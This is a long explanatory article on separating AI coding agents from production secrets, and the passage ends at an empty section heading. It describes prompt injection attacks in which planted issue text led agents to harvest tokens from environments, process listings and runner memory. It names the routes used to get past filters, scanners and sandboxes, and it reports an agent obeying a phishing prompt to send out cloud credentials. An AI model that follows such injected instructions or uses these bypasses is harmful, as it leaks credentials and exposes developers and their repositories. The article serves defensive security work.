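# Separating AI coding agents from production secrets

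## How a coding agent works and where its credentials sit

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to an ordinary program that lets it work on software by opening and changing files, running commands and submitting the result for review. Many of the systems it works with require proof of identity, so passwords, keys and tokens (called credentials or secrets) end up on the machine where the agent runs. Some of them may give access to production, the live systems and data that users depend on. The agent also reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and some of that text can influence what it does. Separating agents from production secrets means keeping those secrets out of the agent's reach, so that a stranger who influences the agent cannot make it give them away.

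### A failing test, from request to pull request

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in its documentation of a developer asking the agent to fix the failing tests in a login module. The job takes four rounds. In the first, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads two files, the module and its tests. In the third, it edits the module and reruns the tests, and all three pass. In the fourth, it tells the developer that the bug is fixed. Most teams would also want the agent to upload the change to their code repository and open a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can review and merge.

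The model in a coding agent takes in a sequence of tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) and produces more tokens. It cannot open a file or start a program itself. To do either, it outputs a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance the shell tool and the command that runs the tests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles these calls. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the enlarged prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" in the same sense.

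The prompt usually grows with each round. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so anything a command printed in the first round is normally sent to the model's provider again in every later round, until the harness condenses the history to save space. Claude Code also writes each message and tool result to a plaintext file in the user's home directory. If a badly written test prints a database password in its error message, the password reaches the provider and a second file on disk without any attack.

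Tools differ a lot in what they can do. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) sorts their effects into reading files, writing files and running commands. Running commands is the broadest by far, since an unrestricted command can use the network, read secrets, rewrite the repository's history or install packages, all with the user's privileges. Even the routine test command in round one can do more than run tests, because a Python test runner imports the project's modules and executes any top-level code in them.

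A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent's commands run. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the one in Claude Code, which uses the operating system to let commands read files but write only inside the project folder, and to block network access by default. A command could still read a key file elsewhere on the disk, but it would have trouble sending the contents anywhere. A sandbox also may not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, and that tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that connect an agent to other services) have to supply their own guardrails.

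### The credentials around the job

Unless the model runs locally, the job needs at least two credentials. The harness sends every prompt to the model's provider over the internet with a model API key, which identifies the account to bill. It also needs a repository token to upload the branch and open the pull request. If the tests connect to a cloud service or a database, they need a cloud key or a database password. The machine may also hold credentials unrelated to the job, such as the key the developer used last week to release a new version.

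People keep these values in a handful of usual places. One is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system attaches to a running program. Programs pass their environment variables on to the programs they start, unless somebody has arranged otherwise, so a key that sits in the harness's environment can turn up in the environment of the test command too. Another is a file in the home directory, where command-line tools for cloud services commonly save a login so that the developer need not type it each time. The third place is easier to forget: the memory of the program that started the job. A program that uses a key has to hold it in memory at some point, and another program on the same machine with enough privileges can read it there. (How hard each of these is to reach from the agent's code is the next section's subject.)

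A thief usually only has to copy a credential's value to use it. Most of the tokens in this job are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), which specifies how programs use these tokens on the web, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in any way that any other party in possession can. The client puts the token in a request header, and the server serves the request if the token is valid. The client never has to prove that it also holds a cryptographic key, so the server cannot tell from the token alone whether the request came from the developer's laptop or a stranger's. With some cloud keys, the client signs requests with the key and never sends it, but someone who has copied the key file can sign requests too.

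A token has a scope, which defines what it permits, and often an expiry time, which is 3,600 seconds in one of the specification's examples. A copy stops working when the original does. These limits help a good deal when a token lasts an hour and can only read one repository, but very little with a cloud administrator's key that someone created two years ago.

The agent cannot run without its model API key, but a hijacked agent can leak it, so the key has to be hidden from the software that is supposed to use it. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes this problem as puzzling and concludes that no such secret should be available anywhere the agent can move freely, whether that is a container or a whole virtual machine.

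### On a laptop and on a runner

On a developer's laptop, the agent normally runs as the developer. Anthropic writes in its Claude Code documentation, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that an agent there has the same access permissions as the user, and so could find and use the user's logins. A developer who asks the agent to fix one failing test therefore gives it access to everything their account can open, without making any further decision.

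A developer can supervise Claude Code while it works. In manual mode, it asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. But Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Recent versions start by default in an automatic mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking. The developer can still press a key to stop the agent, but this only helps if they are watching the screen.

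The other common setting is a runner, a machine that carries out automated build and test jobs for a repository. GitHub, a code-hosting service, offers this as GitHub Actions. A team commits a workflow, a file that defines one or more jobs and the event, or trigger, that starts them. GitHub runs each job in its own virtual machine or container, as a series of steps. Its documentation gives the example of a workflow that labels every new issue (a bug report or request posted on the repository's page). If one of the steps runs a coding agent, the workflow can also attempt to fix the reported bug.

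Anyone with an account can normally open an issue on a public repository. If a new issue or comment triggers the workflow, and the team has added no check on who wrote it, a stranger can start the agent at any hour and supply the text it works from. With nobody there to approve the agent's actions, "the harness becomes the security boundary", in the words of Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, because the harness holds the approval logic, tool permissions and path restrictions.

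A team can store credentials with GitHub as secrets, at the level of the organisation, the repository or a deployment environment. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. A job secret is a secret that a job receives in this way, and the workflow can pass it to a step as an input or an environment variable. The job also has a repository token, called GITHUB_TOKEN. Explicit inclusion is a good rule, but a job whose agent calls a commercial model usually starts with at least one secret, the API key used to pay for the model.

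Secrets available to a job are hard to hide from code running in it. GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains that an attacker who can run commands on the runner can read secrets directly from environment variables. GitHub scrubs from memory the secrets that a workflow doesn't reference, but acknowledges there that a determined attacker can harvest GITHUB_TOKEN and any secret the workflow references. It also redacts secrets that a job prints to its log, but warns that this only guards against accidental exposure. Splitting the work into several jobs does not by itself protect secrets, because GitHub cautions that jobs in a workflow can interfere with one another, for example when one writes files to a shared directory that a later one processes.

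A workflow's access to secrets and write permissions depends heavily on what triggers it. An outside contributor usually makes a fork, a personal copy of the repository, and sends a pull request from it. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a job started by the ordinary pull-request trigger in that case gets no secrets except GITHUB_TOKEN, which is read-only, and a maintainer may have to approve the run if the contributor is new. A variant trigger, pull_request_target, runs in the context of the repository's own main branch so that a workflow can label or comment on such pull requests. GitHub warns against running the contributor's code there, because the code could gain access to secrets or write permissions.

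The fork rules don't cover jobs triggered by new issues or comments, so these jobs may have repository secrets and a token with write access. Without an agent, the text of an issue is dangerous mainly if a careless workflow pastes it into a script. A coding agent increases the risk because it treats the text as a description of work to do and can run shell commands.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

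Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the text arrives through the user's own request. Anthropic reports a controlled exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt in what looked like an ordinary email from a colleague, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials file to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The defences inside the model had little to detect, because they look for departures from what the user wants and here the user had supplied the instruction.

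Indirect prompt injection arrives through material that the agent reads while working. Bouras and colleagues open with the same small job, a failing test in a login module. Someone has planted a test file that prints an official-looking notice among the test results, and the notice contains an instruction to change the source file that holds a signing key. If the agent makes the change, the attacker can forge logins. Bouras and colleagues list five places in a repair job where such text can sit: the project's README, an instruction file that the harness loads automatically, skill files (reusable prompt templates stored with the project), the source code itself, and the output of commands. An agent can hardly fix a test without reading at least the source code and the command output. On a runner, the text of the issue or comment that triggered the job is another such place.

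A model may follow instructions from the wrong place because it receives all its text as a single sequence of tokens, even if the harness records where each piece came from. The sequence does contain labels. Bolin lists four roles in Codex's prompts, in falling order of priority (system, developer, user, assistant), and tool output has its own item type. But the labels are also input to the model, and their effect depends on how well training has taught the model to respect them. Databases solved a similar problem by letting a program send the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data.

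The agent has to act on what it reads to do its job, so better labels would not fully solve the problem. It uses error messages to work out what to change. A contributor's guide may require running a formatting tool before uploading anything, and the user would be annoyed if the agent didn't do so. The automatically loaded instruction file is meant to direct the agent, and any contributor to the repository can edit it. Whether a given sentence is a legitimate instruction or a planted one often depends on who wrote it and why, which may not be clear from the sentence itself.

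Developers train models to be sceptical of instructions from untrusted sources, or put a classifier in front to flag suspicious text. Both approaches reduce attacks, but Bouras and colleagues point out that each still makes a probabilistic decision about whether some text is an instruction. They cite a study in which attacks on production coding editors succeeded up to 84% of the time. In their own small trial, with five Python repair tasks and text planted in each of the five places, the injected action went through in 33 to 47 of 75 runs under the three conventional permission schemes used for comparison. Anthropic reports far lower rates for Claude Opus 4.7, one of its earlier models, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and about 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The tests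 are too different to compare directly, but the choice of model plainly matters. The 100-attempt figure is more relevant to an agent that starts whenever someone posts an issue, because a stranger who fails can post another.

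## What it means for an agent to share a runtime with a credential

If a stranger can keep trying until an injection works, the damage depends on which credentials the hijacked agent can reach. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* quotes Aonan Guan, a security engineer who broke into three vendors' agents in 2026, as saying the danger lies in agents with "execution tools in the same runtime as production secrets". A runtime is the machine, container or process tree where the agent's code runs, plus everything readable from there. Teams can easily overlook credentials in it because they check only the ones they gave the agent, not all those it could find.

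### Reachable credentials

A credential is reachable if at least one action open to code the agent can run would read its value.

An agent can run code well beyond its list of tools. An agent with a shell can write a program and run it, and one that may only edit files and run the project's tests can do the same by putting the program in a test file. The agent can also run code from packages that the project installs.

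A credential is reachable if the agent could take an action that reveals its value, even if the agent never does and has no reason to. A cloud key in a forgotten file is reachable even when the agent is only correcting spelling mistakes. A well-trained model is less likely to look for the key but can still reach it. The agent can also reach a credential through several harmless steps that together reveal its value, or by reading an encoded copy that code can decode.

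An agent can use a credential without being able to read it. For example, a separate program can hold the repository token and upload the agent's branch for it. A hijacked agent could still misuse that arrangement, as a later section discusses, but it couldn't leak the token. Reading a credential is also different from exfiltrating it. If a key is in the agent's environment, the agent can still read it even when every outgoing connection is blocked. And a coding agent can always send data out somehow, because its job is to publish text in pull requests and comments.

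Whether an agent can reach a credential depends on the set-up, so the same product can be safe in one place and exposed in another. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skills, which can contain scripts as well as instructions. A skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service, but under Claude Code on a laptop it runs with the user's full privileges unless the user turns on isolation.

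An agent shares a runtime with a credential when its code can read the value without requesting it from another machine. The value may be in the agent's own environment or prompt, in a file, or in another process. A credential on another machine isn't strictly in the same runtime, but if the agent's machine holds a token that can retrieve it, a thief can still get the credential.

### In the agent's own environment or prompt

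If a credential is in the prompt, the model can repeat it in a reply or commit message without having to search for it. The model can print a credential stored in an environment variable with a single command.

To remove this exposure, the operator starts the agent with only a short list of permitted, non-secret variables and gives the credential to another program. Deleting a secret variable after the agent starts usually doesn't remove it from the record Linux keeps of each process's starting environment. Once a password has been in the prompt, the provider and the disk may already hold copies, so it is safest to replace the password.

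Telling the model never to reveal secrets doesn't remove the exposure. Redacting the job's log doesn't remove it either, because redaction matches known strings and code can print the value in another form. Filtering the variables out of the agent's shell removes them from that environment, but the program that started the shell may still have them.

### In a file the same user can read

Operating systems mostly grant access to files by user account, so an agent on a developer's laptop can normally open the developer's key files. Attackers were exploiting this by August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* describes malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build tool. They contained a script that prompted AI command-line tools already on the victim's machine to search for sensitive files. Its targets included GitHub tokens, SSH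 keys (which log a user in to other machines) and cryptocurrency wallets, and it uploaded what it found to a new public repository under the victim's own account. The malicious versions were available for only five hours and 20 minutes, but the security firm StepSecurity estimated that thousands of developers may have been exposed.

Skills create the same exposure, because their scripts run with the user's privileges once the user approves the skill. Li and colleagues cite a campaign that ran throughout July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens from developers' workstations and from runners.

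Agents also write such files themselves. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of this file. In 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets exposed, Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file. Claude Code adds the file to a list of files for Git to ignore on the developer's machine, but that list isn't copied with the project. Secret scanners often miss these passwords because they look for the formats of known keys, and a typed password looks like any other word in a command.

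The dependable remedies are to run the agent under a separate account that can't read the file, or in a container or virtual machine whose disk doesn't contain it. A container stops helping if someone mounts the developer's home directory inside it. A sandbox rule that denies reading certain paths also works, but only for the paths it lists.

Reading a credential is enough to steal it, so limits on writing, such as those in Claude Code's sandbox, don't protect a credential in the agent's runtime. Neither does a "read-only" mode.

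### In another process on the same machine

The operating system's rules determine whether the agent's code can read a credential that another program is using. On Linux, a program can normally read the starting environment of other programs that run under the same account. It may also be able to read their memory if it has administrator rights or the system permits debugging. On a runner, the software that manages the job holds the job's tokens, and the agent's commands run underneath it.

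Researchers at Novee Security got at credentials in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, the same way. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that they read the environment of the parent process, the program that had started the agent's command. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

Putting the program that holds the credential on another machine removes this exposure. A boundary on the same machine can also remove it, but this requires a separate account, no administrator rights for the agent, and a container with its own view of the running processes and its own temporary files. Banning one command that lists processes isn't enough, because the agent can get the same information in other ways. A network firewall doesn't help either, because programs on one machine can communicate without using the network.

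### On another machine, in exchange for a local token

Many automated jobs no longer store a long-lived cloud or publishing key. Instead, they hold a token that lets them request a temporary credential when they need one. The usual mechanism is OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. GitHub confirms that a request comes from a certain workflow, and a cloud provider or package registry then issues a short-lived credential. This is safer because there is no long-lived key to steal, but any code that can read the request token can also request a credential.

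*Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (2026) describes an attack of this kind. Instructions hidden in an issue led Claude Code, on a runner, to read the request token from its process environment. An attacker could then have exchanged that token for a credential that had never been on the runner, with write access to the repository that holds the source of Claude Code's own GitHub add-on. Thousands of other repositories load the add-on from there.

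The operator can remove this exposure by not granting the job permission to request the credential, or by configuring the issuing service to refuse jobs that strangers can trigger. Shortening the credential's lifetime isn't enough, because the exchange takes seconds. TechRadar's *Security experts discover critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex* reports that researchers at BeyondTrust exploited a flaw in how Codex handled branch names to take GitHub tokens from inside its container and move on to other parts of GitHub. OpenAI corrected the input handling, tightened the controls on tokens inside containers, and limited the tokens' scope and lifetime, though even a narrow, short-lived token is exposed if the agent can read it.

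### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026, Guan published an attack that he had developed against Anthropic's agent and then confirmed on two others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He called it Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that attackers use to direct malware. His attack needed no such server, because the instructions arrived in GitHub issues, comments and pull-request titles, and the credentials also left through GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which reproduces Guan's account, and Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* give the results for each agent.

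| Agent | Credentials it gave up | Where they came out | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic API key, GITHUB_TOKEN | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Gemini API key | A public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | GITHUB_TOKEN, Copilot API token, a personal access token, a job nonce (a one-time value) | A file in the agent's own pull request | $500 |

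Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security problems. Its harness pasted the pull request's title into the prompt, placed no restriction on the model's tools, and passed all of its environment variables to the process that ran the model. Both credentials were therefore in the agent's environment. The planted title led the agent to collect them and present them as a security finding. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, which maintainers seldom read but an attacker might.

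An outsider could not do this to every repository, because GitHub's rules for forks limit the attack to repositories whose owners have chosen a trigger that provides secrets. The attack on Gemini CLI Action used an issue and its comments, to which those rules don't apply. The agent, which was there to help with issues, responded to this one by posting the API key for its model.

Copilot is the hard case because GitHub had tried to prevent this. The attack also needed a maintainer to assign Copilot an issue the attacker had filed. The issue's visible text was harmless, but it contained instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but the agent can read. Copilot's harness removed sensitive variables from the shell's environment before running any command. Anyone who inspected the shell would have found no secrets and might reasonably have concluded that the agent had no access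 to them.

Under the definition, the agent still shared a runtime with the credentials, because its shell could reach them throughout. GitHub's filter had removed them from the agent's own environment, but the harness's main process still had the full set of variables, and so did a server that supplied the agent with extra tools. The shell could run an ordinary command that lists the machine's processes along with their environments. All four credentials came from the tool server's process.

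GitHub's other two protections were meant to stop secrets from leaving the runtime. A scanner checked the agent's changes for strings that looked like tokens, but it recognised them by their opening characters, which changed when the text was encoded. A firewall limited which outside addresses the agent could contact, but it had to allow GitHub itself so that the agent could submit its work.

Anthropic rated the flaw in its product critical, at 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. It also said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic blocked only the program Guan had used to list processes, and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objected that another ordinary command gives the same result, although SecurityWeek notes that he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. Google added warnings to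 the system prompt but did not change the agent's tools, and neither company moved any credentials as part of its changes.

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue without significant risk and said that it could not reproduce the attack. Guan then sent GitHub the filter's code, recovered from the published product, as proof that it had meant to prevent the attack. GitHub reopened the report, paid the bounty and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was looking for ways to restrict. This second reply is the most accurate of the three. Techzine reports that GitHub had announced plans in March for more narrowly scoped secrets and an outbound firewall in GitHub Actions.

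According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier administrators use to track vulnerabilities. Teams on older versions may not have known they had anything to fix.

Most of the stolen credentials were ones the agents needed for their own work, and a model API key doesn't open a customer database. But the commands that exposed them returned every environment variable. If the same job had held a production database password as a variable, the agent would probably have published that too. Guan advises giving each agent a short list of the tools, secrets and network addresses its task requires, instead of blocking individual commands. Novee's findings, published in July, are consistent with this advice. Help Net Security quotes its researcher as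 saying that the real flaws are in the harness's trust decisions and that prompt injection is only the delivery mechanism.

### Codex and the memory of the runner

A filter on environment variables is a fairly weak barrier, so the Copilot case doesn't show whether a proper sandbox would have been enough. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 11 November 2026) describes an attack on a workflow that did use one. The workflow, in OpenAI's public repository for Codex, ran Codex on new issues to suggest labels for them. Software from Depi, the security company where Worty and Madder are researchers, had flagged the workflow as a risk, but some of Depi's customers had taken the warning for a false positive.

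According to Antipov's *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, which put the title and text of each issue directly into the prompt. In Depi's tests, planted text got Codex to run shell commands. The commands ran in a Linux sandbox that restricted their access to files, other processes and the network. The agent's environment contained no GitHub tokens, but they were in the memory of the runner, the software that managed the job. The runner uses .NET, Microsoft's platform for running programs, which had left local debugging channels in the machine's temporary directory. The sandbox did not block these channels, and the researchers used them to read the runner's memory and extract GITHUB_TOKEN and ACTIONS_RUNTIME_TOKEN.

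Codex's sandbox was a much stronger barrier than Copilot's filter, since it was supposed to stop commands from interfering with other processes. But the agent's commands still shared a machine and a temporary directory with the runner's software, which was enough to get around the sandbox.

The two tokens could not publish a new version of Codex by themselves. The researchers planned to use GitHub's cache, which stores files from one job so that later jobs can start faster. If a job that strangers can influence can write to the cache, and a trusted job later restores those files, the trusted job may run the attacker's code. *Clinejection* describes a similar route from an agent that sorted issues for Cline, another coding agent, to Cline's release pipeline. In Depi's chain, the cache led to a more privileged build job and eventually to an OIDC token. An attacker could use that token to publish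 to npm, the registry from which developers download Codex, without a stored npm password. This is only loosely an exchange of a local token for a remote credential, because the token on the first runner would have been used to plant code that used the publishing right later, in a different job.

Worty and Madder write that they gained control over what OpenAI could publish under the real package's name, and that this was not a test environment. Antipov makes a narrower claim, that Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test set-up, and there is no evidence that anyone published a malicious version. The researchers also tested the escape with the sandbox in workspace-write mode, which lets commands change files in the project folder, while OpenAI's public configuration used the stricter read-only mode. Nobody has fully demonstrated the chain against OpenAI's actual configuration.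 Depi did show that tokens missing from an agent's environment can still be reachable from inside a sandbox, and this finding doesn't depend on whether the attack would have reached npm.

A change that GitHub had made in June also weakens the later steps. Before it, GitHub gave every job a token that could read and write the cache, whatever had triggered the job. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) acknowledges that this opened a path to production secrets in more trusted workflows. Since 26 June, a job gets a read-only cache token if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event and the job runs in the context of the repository's default branch. A job that starts when a stranger opens an issue normally meets both conditions. Jobs started by an ordinary push or a schedule can still write to the cache. GitHub later added a setting, cache-mode, that lets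 a team limit cache access for a single workflow or job.

After GitHub's change, the trusted build job still holds its credentials and restores files from the cache, but the untrusted job's token can no longer write to that cache. This removes the fourth degree of reachability by reducing what a local token can do.

After Depi reported the flaw, for an initial bounty of $1,000, OpenAI replaced the agent in the labelling workflow with a direct call to the model through its Responses API. The model receives the issue and returns text, but has no tools for running commands. A stranger can still write an issue that makes the model choose a silly label, but the model can no longer start a program to search the runner's memory, even if the tokens are still there. This is safe as long as the workflow treats the model's answer as a label and never runs it as a command.

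OpenAI lost very little by removing the shell from the labelling job, which had never needed one. But an agent that fixes failing tests has to run them, so the credentials have to be kept outside its runtime instead.

### Hiding a variable and moving a credential

Hiding a variable removes one way to read the credential, but the value is still on the machine. The defence works only if the people who maintain the harness also find and close every other way to read it, including process listings, debugging channels, saved settings and whatever the next software update adds. GitHub's engineers missed process listings, and the sandbox around Codex did not block debugging channels.

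Another Codex flaw involved a barrier inside a single process. IlSoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host* reports that Codex Desktop ran trusted and untrusted JavaScript in separate contexts that shared the same area of memory, and used a secret value to mark requests from the trusted side. Researchers at the company Accomplish had the untrusted code find the secret in that memory and use it to run commands outside the sandbox. The attack worked in read-only mode. It involved a different component from the one Depi tested, so it doesn't prove that Depi's chain would have worked against OpenAI's configuration, but it is a reason not to trust a mode just because it is called read-only. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

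Moving a credential to another machine makes all of these local searches useless, because no process, file or memory within the agent's reach contains the value. The agent can only send requests to the program that holds the credential, and that program's code determines the response. Its developers have to get a small set of permitted requests right, which is much more manageable than finding every way to read a computer's memory. But if they let the program return the credential to anyone who presents a token, and the agent holds that token, the credential is as reachable as it was before the move.

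## How text from a stranger becomes a stolen credential

A reachable credential can sit on a machine for years without anyone stealing it. For a stranger to steal it by prompt injection, five things have to be true at once:

1. The stranger can put text in front of the agent.
2. The model acts on the text.
3. The harness carries out the action the model asks for.
4. A credential is reachable from there.
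5. There is a way to get its value out to the stranger.

The theft requires all five conditions, so a team can stop it by preventing any one of them every time. The important distinction is therefore between conditions a team can rule out and those it can only make less common.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, described what he called the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A stranger can trick an agent that has all three into sending out the private data, so Willison advised against combining them.

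| Condition for theft | In the trifecta | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text reaches the agent | Exposure to untrusted content | What triggers the job, and everything the agent reads |
| The model acts on it | Taken for granted | The model's training, and any classifier in front of it |
| The harness carries out the action | Taken for granted | The harness's permissions and checks |
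| A credential is reachable | Access to private data | Where the operator keeps credentials |
| There is a way out | Ability to communicate externally | Network rules, and what the agent may publish |

Willison's version is better for deciding which tools to connect to an agent, because he assumes that a model exposed to hostile text will sooner or later follow it. The two extra conditions are worth listing separately because vendors have put much of their effort into them. His "private data" also covers more than credentials. A stolen credential is worse than a stolen folder of email, because the thief can come back and do more with it, under an identity that the server accepts.

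Repeated attempts also affect the conditions differently. Whether the model obeys is partly a matter of chance, so the more issues a stranger posts, the more likely it is to obey one of them. Posting more issues can't put a missing credential on the runner. The harness's rules and the open exits also stay the same until somebody changes them.

### Keeping strangers' text away from the agent

Many automated jobs pass text from strangers directly to the model. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman describes workflows that pasted issues, pull-request descriptions or commit messages into an agent's prompt and gave the agent privileged tokens and tools for running commands or editing issues. Daelman's employer, Aikido Security, says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. It also affected Google's repository for Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted new issues.

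Google's workflow followed standard security advice by storing the title and text of each issue in environment variables instead of pasting them into a script, which prevents a shell from running the text as a command. This didn't prevent prompt injection, because the model still received the same text. The agent had a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token, a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access, and a tool for editing issues. In Aikido's test, planted text got the agent to write credentials into the body of the issue. Aikido used a private copy of the repository and test credentials, so it took no real Google tokens. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

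One remedy is to let only trusted people start the agent. By default, the GitHub add-ons for Claude Code and Codex refuse anyone without write access to the repository, but a team can turn this restriction off with one setting. Daelman calls turning it off in Claude Code's add-on extremely dangerous, because Aikido could then almost always leak a privileged token, even if the workflow kept the issue out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with a tool. To create the same risk in Codex, the team would also have to weaken a second protective setting.

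Even with the restriction on, Claude Code's add-on let some strangers through. In *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reports that the add-on checked whether a person had write access but accepted every GitHub App without checking its permissions. A GitHub App is an automated account through which a program acts on GitHub. An administrator normally has to install an app before it can change a repository, but any app can open an issue on a public repository without being installed there, so an attacker only had to register one.

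The add-on had two modes. The one that responds to mentions of Claude also checked that the account belonged to a human, but the one for automated jobs did not. From there, the attack led to the OIDC request token and to write access to the add-on's source, as described earlier. Anthropic fixed the check in January 2026, four days after RyotaK reported it.

RyotaK then found a simpler problem. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues came with the restriction on outsiders turned off, and many repositories had copied it. Anthropic warned in the documentation that the setting was risky and advised using it only in jobs with very limited permissions, such as permission to edit issues. Even that permission was risky, because an outsider who stole a token with it could edit a maintainer's issue after the maintainer had asked Claude for help but before Claude read the text. The check on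 who had opened the issue would pass, and Claude would read the outsider's words. Anthropic changed the add-on to ignore issues and comments edited after the job is triggered.

According to RyotaK, attackers were already exploiting variants of these misconfigurations before the article appeared on 1 June. The same week, Microsoft (2026) reported that its threat researchers had found the add-on could expose workflow secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub content.

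Checking who starts a job is worth doing because it excludes most casual attackers. But an agent that a maintainer starts still reads issues, packages and error messages that other people wrote. A company with a private repository, few outside dependencies and no web access for its agent might come close to excluding strangers' text. A public project can't do that if it wants its agent to work on bugs that the public reports.

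### Relying on the model to refuse

Models have become much better at resisting planted instructions. In May 2026, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of roughly 0.1% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.7, and later models may do better still. One objection is therefore that these attacks will matter less as models improve, because a well-trained model will recognise a planted instruction and ignore it.

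A small chance per attempt can still add up. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

For 1,000 attempts, this is 1 − 0.368, or about 63%. An attacker would reach even odds after about 700.

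Anthropic's own figures give some reason to doubt the assumption that attempts are independent. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 9.5%, but Anthropic measured 5 to 6%, even though these attackers could adapt. Rounding could explain the gap, since a true rate of 0.055% might be reported as "roughly 0.1%" and would give about 5.4%. Another possible explanation is that failures cluster. If the model resists almost any text in some situations, a second attempt there is likely to fail for the same reason as the first, so repeated attempts add less to the chance of success than the formula predicts. If each further hundred attempts does as well as the first, the measured 5 to 6% gives a 40 to 46% chance of at least one success over 1,000 attempts.

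The attacker can also benefit when attempts aren't independent. Someone who learns from each refusal should improve, and a text that works once may keep working. These percentages aren't forecasts for a real repository, but they show why a team shouldn't treat 0.1% as close enough to zero when trying again takes almost no effort.

An attacker can test text in private until it works reliably and then post a single public issue, rather than a thousand strange ones that maintainers would probably notice. Anyone can read the workflow file in a public repository and pay to use the same model. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes testing an attack on a copy of Cline's repository with his own API key. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran the planted command in every test.

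Success rates also depend heavily on what the planted text asks for and where the model finds it. Singh, Yang and Chen (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, tested malicious issues written as requests for work. Across Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code, 66.5% of them got past every guardrail in both the model and the harness. For Codex Desktop alone, the figure was 79.2%. The model is probably less likely to treat such an issue as an attack, because the issue is its assigned task. These figures come from a different benchmark than Anthropic's, so the two aren't comparable, but they are a good reason not to apply a vendor's 0.1% to every kind of attack. Newer models haven't ended the problem. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a working attack on Claude Code and Codex with models that include Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel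 Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the attack needed no plugins or special configuration.

Better recognition of planted text helps least when the user supplies the text, as in the phishing exercise in which Claude sent off an employee's cloud credentials in nearly every run. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Refusing every request to send a credentials file to an outside address would be a sensible rule for most users, but developers sometimes have to copy credentials from one system to another, and the model can't always tell a new server from a thief's. Anthropic concludes that the only defence that holds here is an environment that blocks the outgoing request and keeps the cloud credentials where Claude can't read them.

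After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack, their internal chat service, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the prompt was now exposed to them too. The staff added a marker string to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### What the harness will carry out

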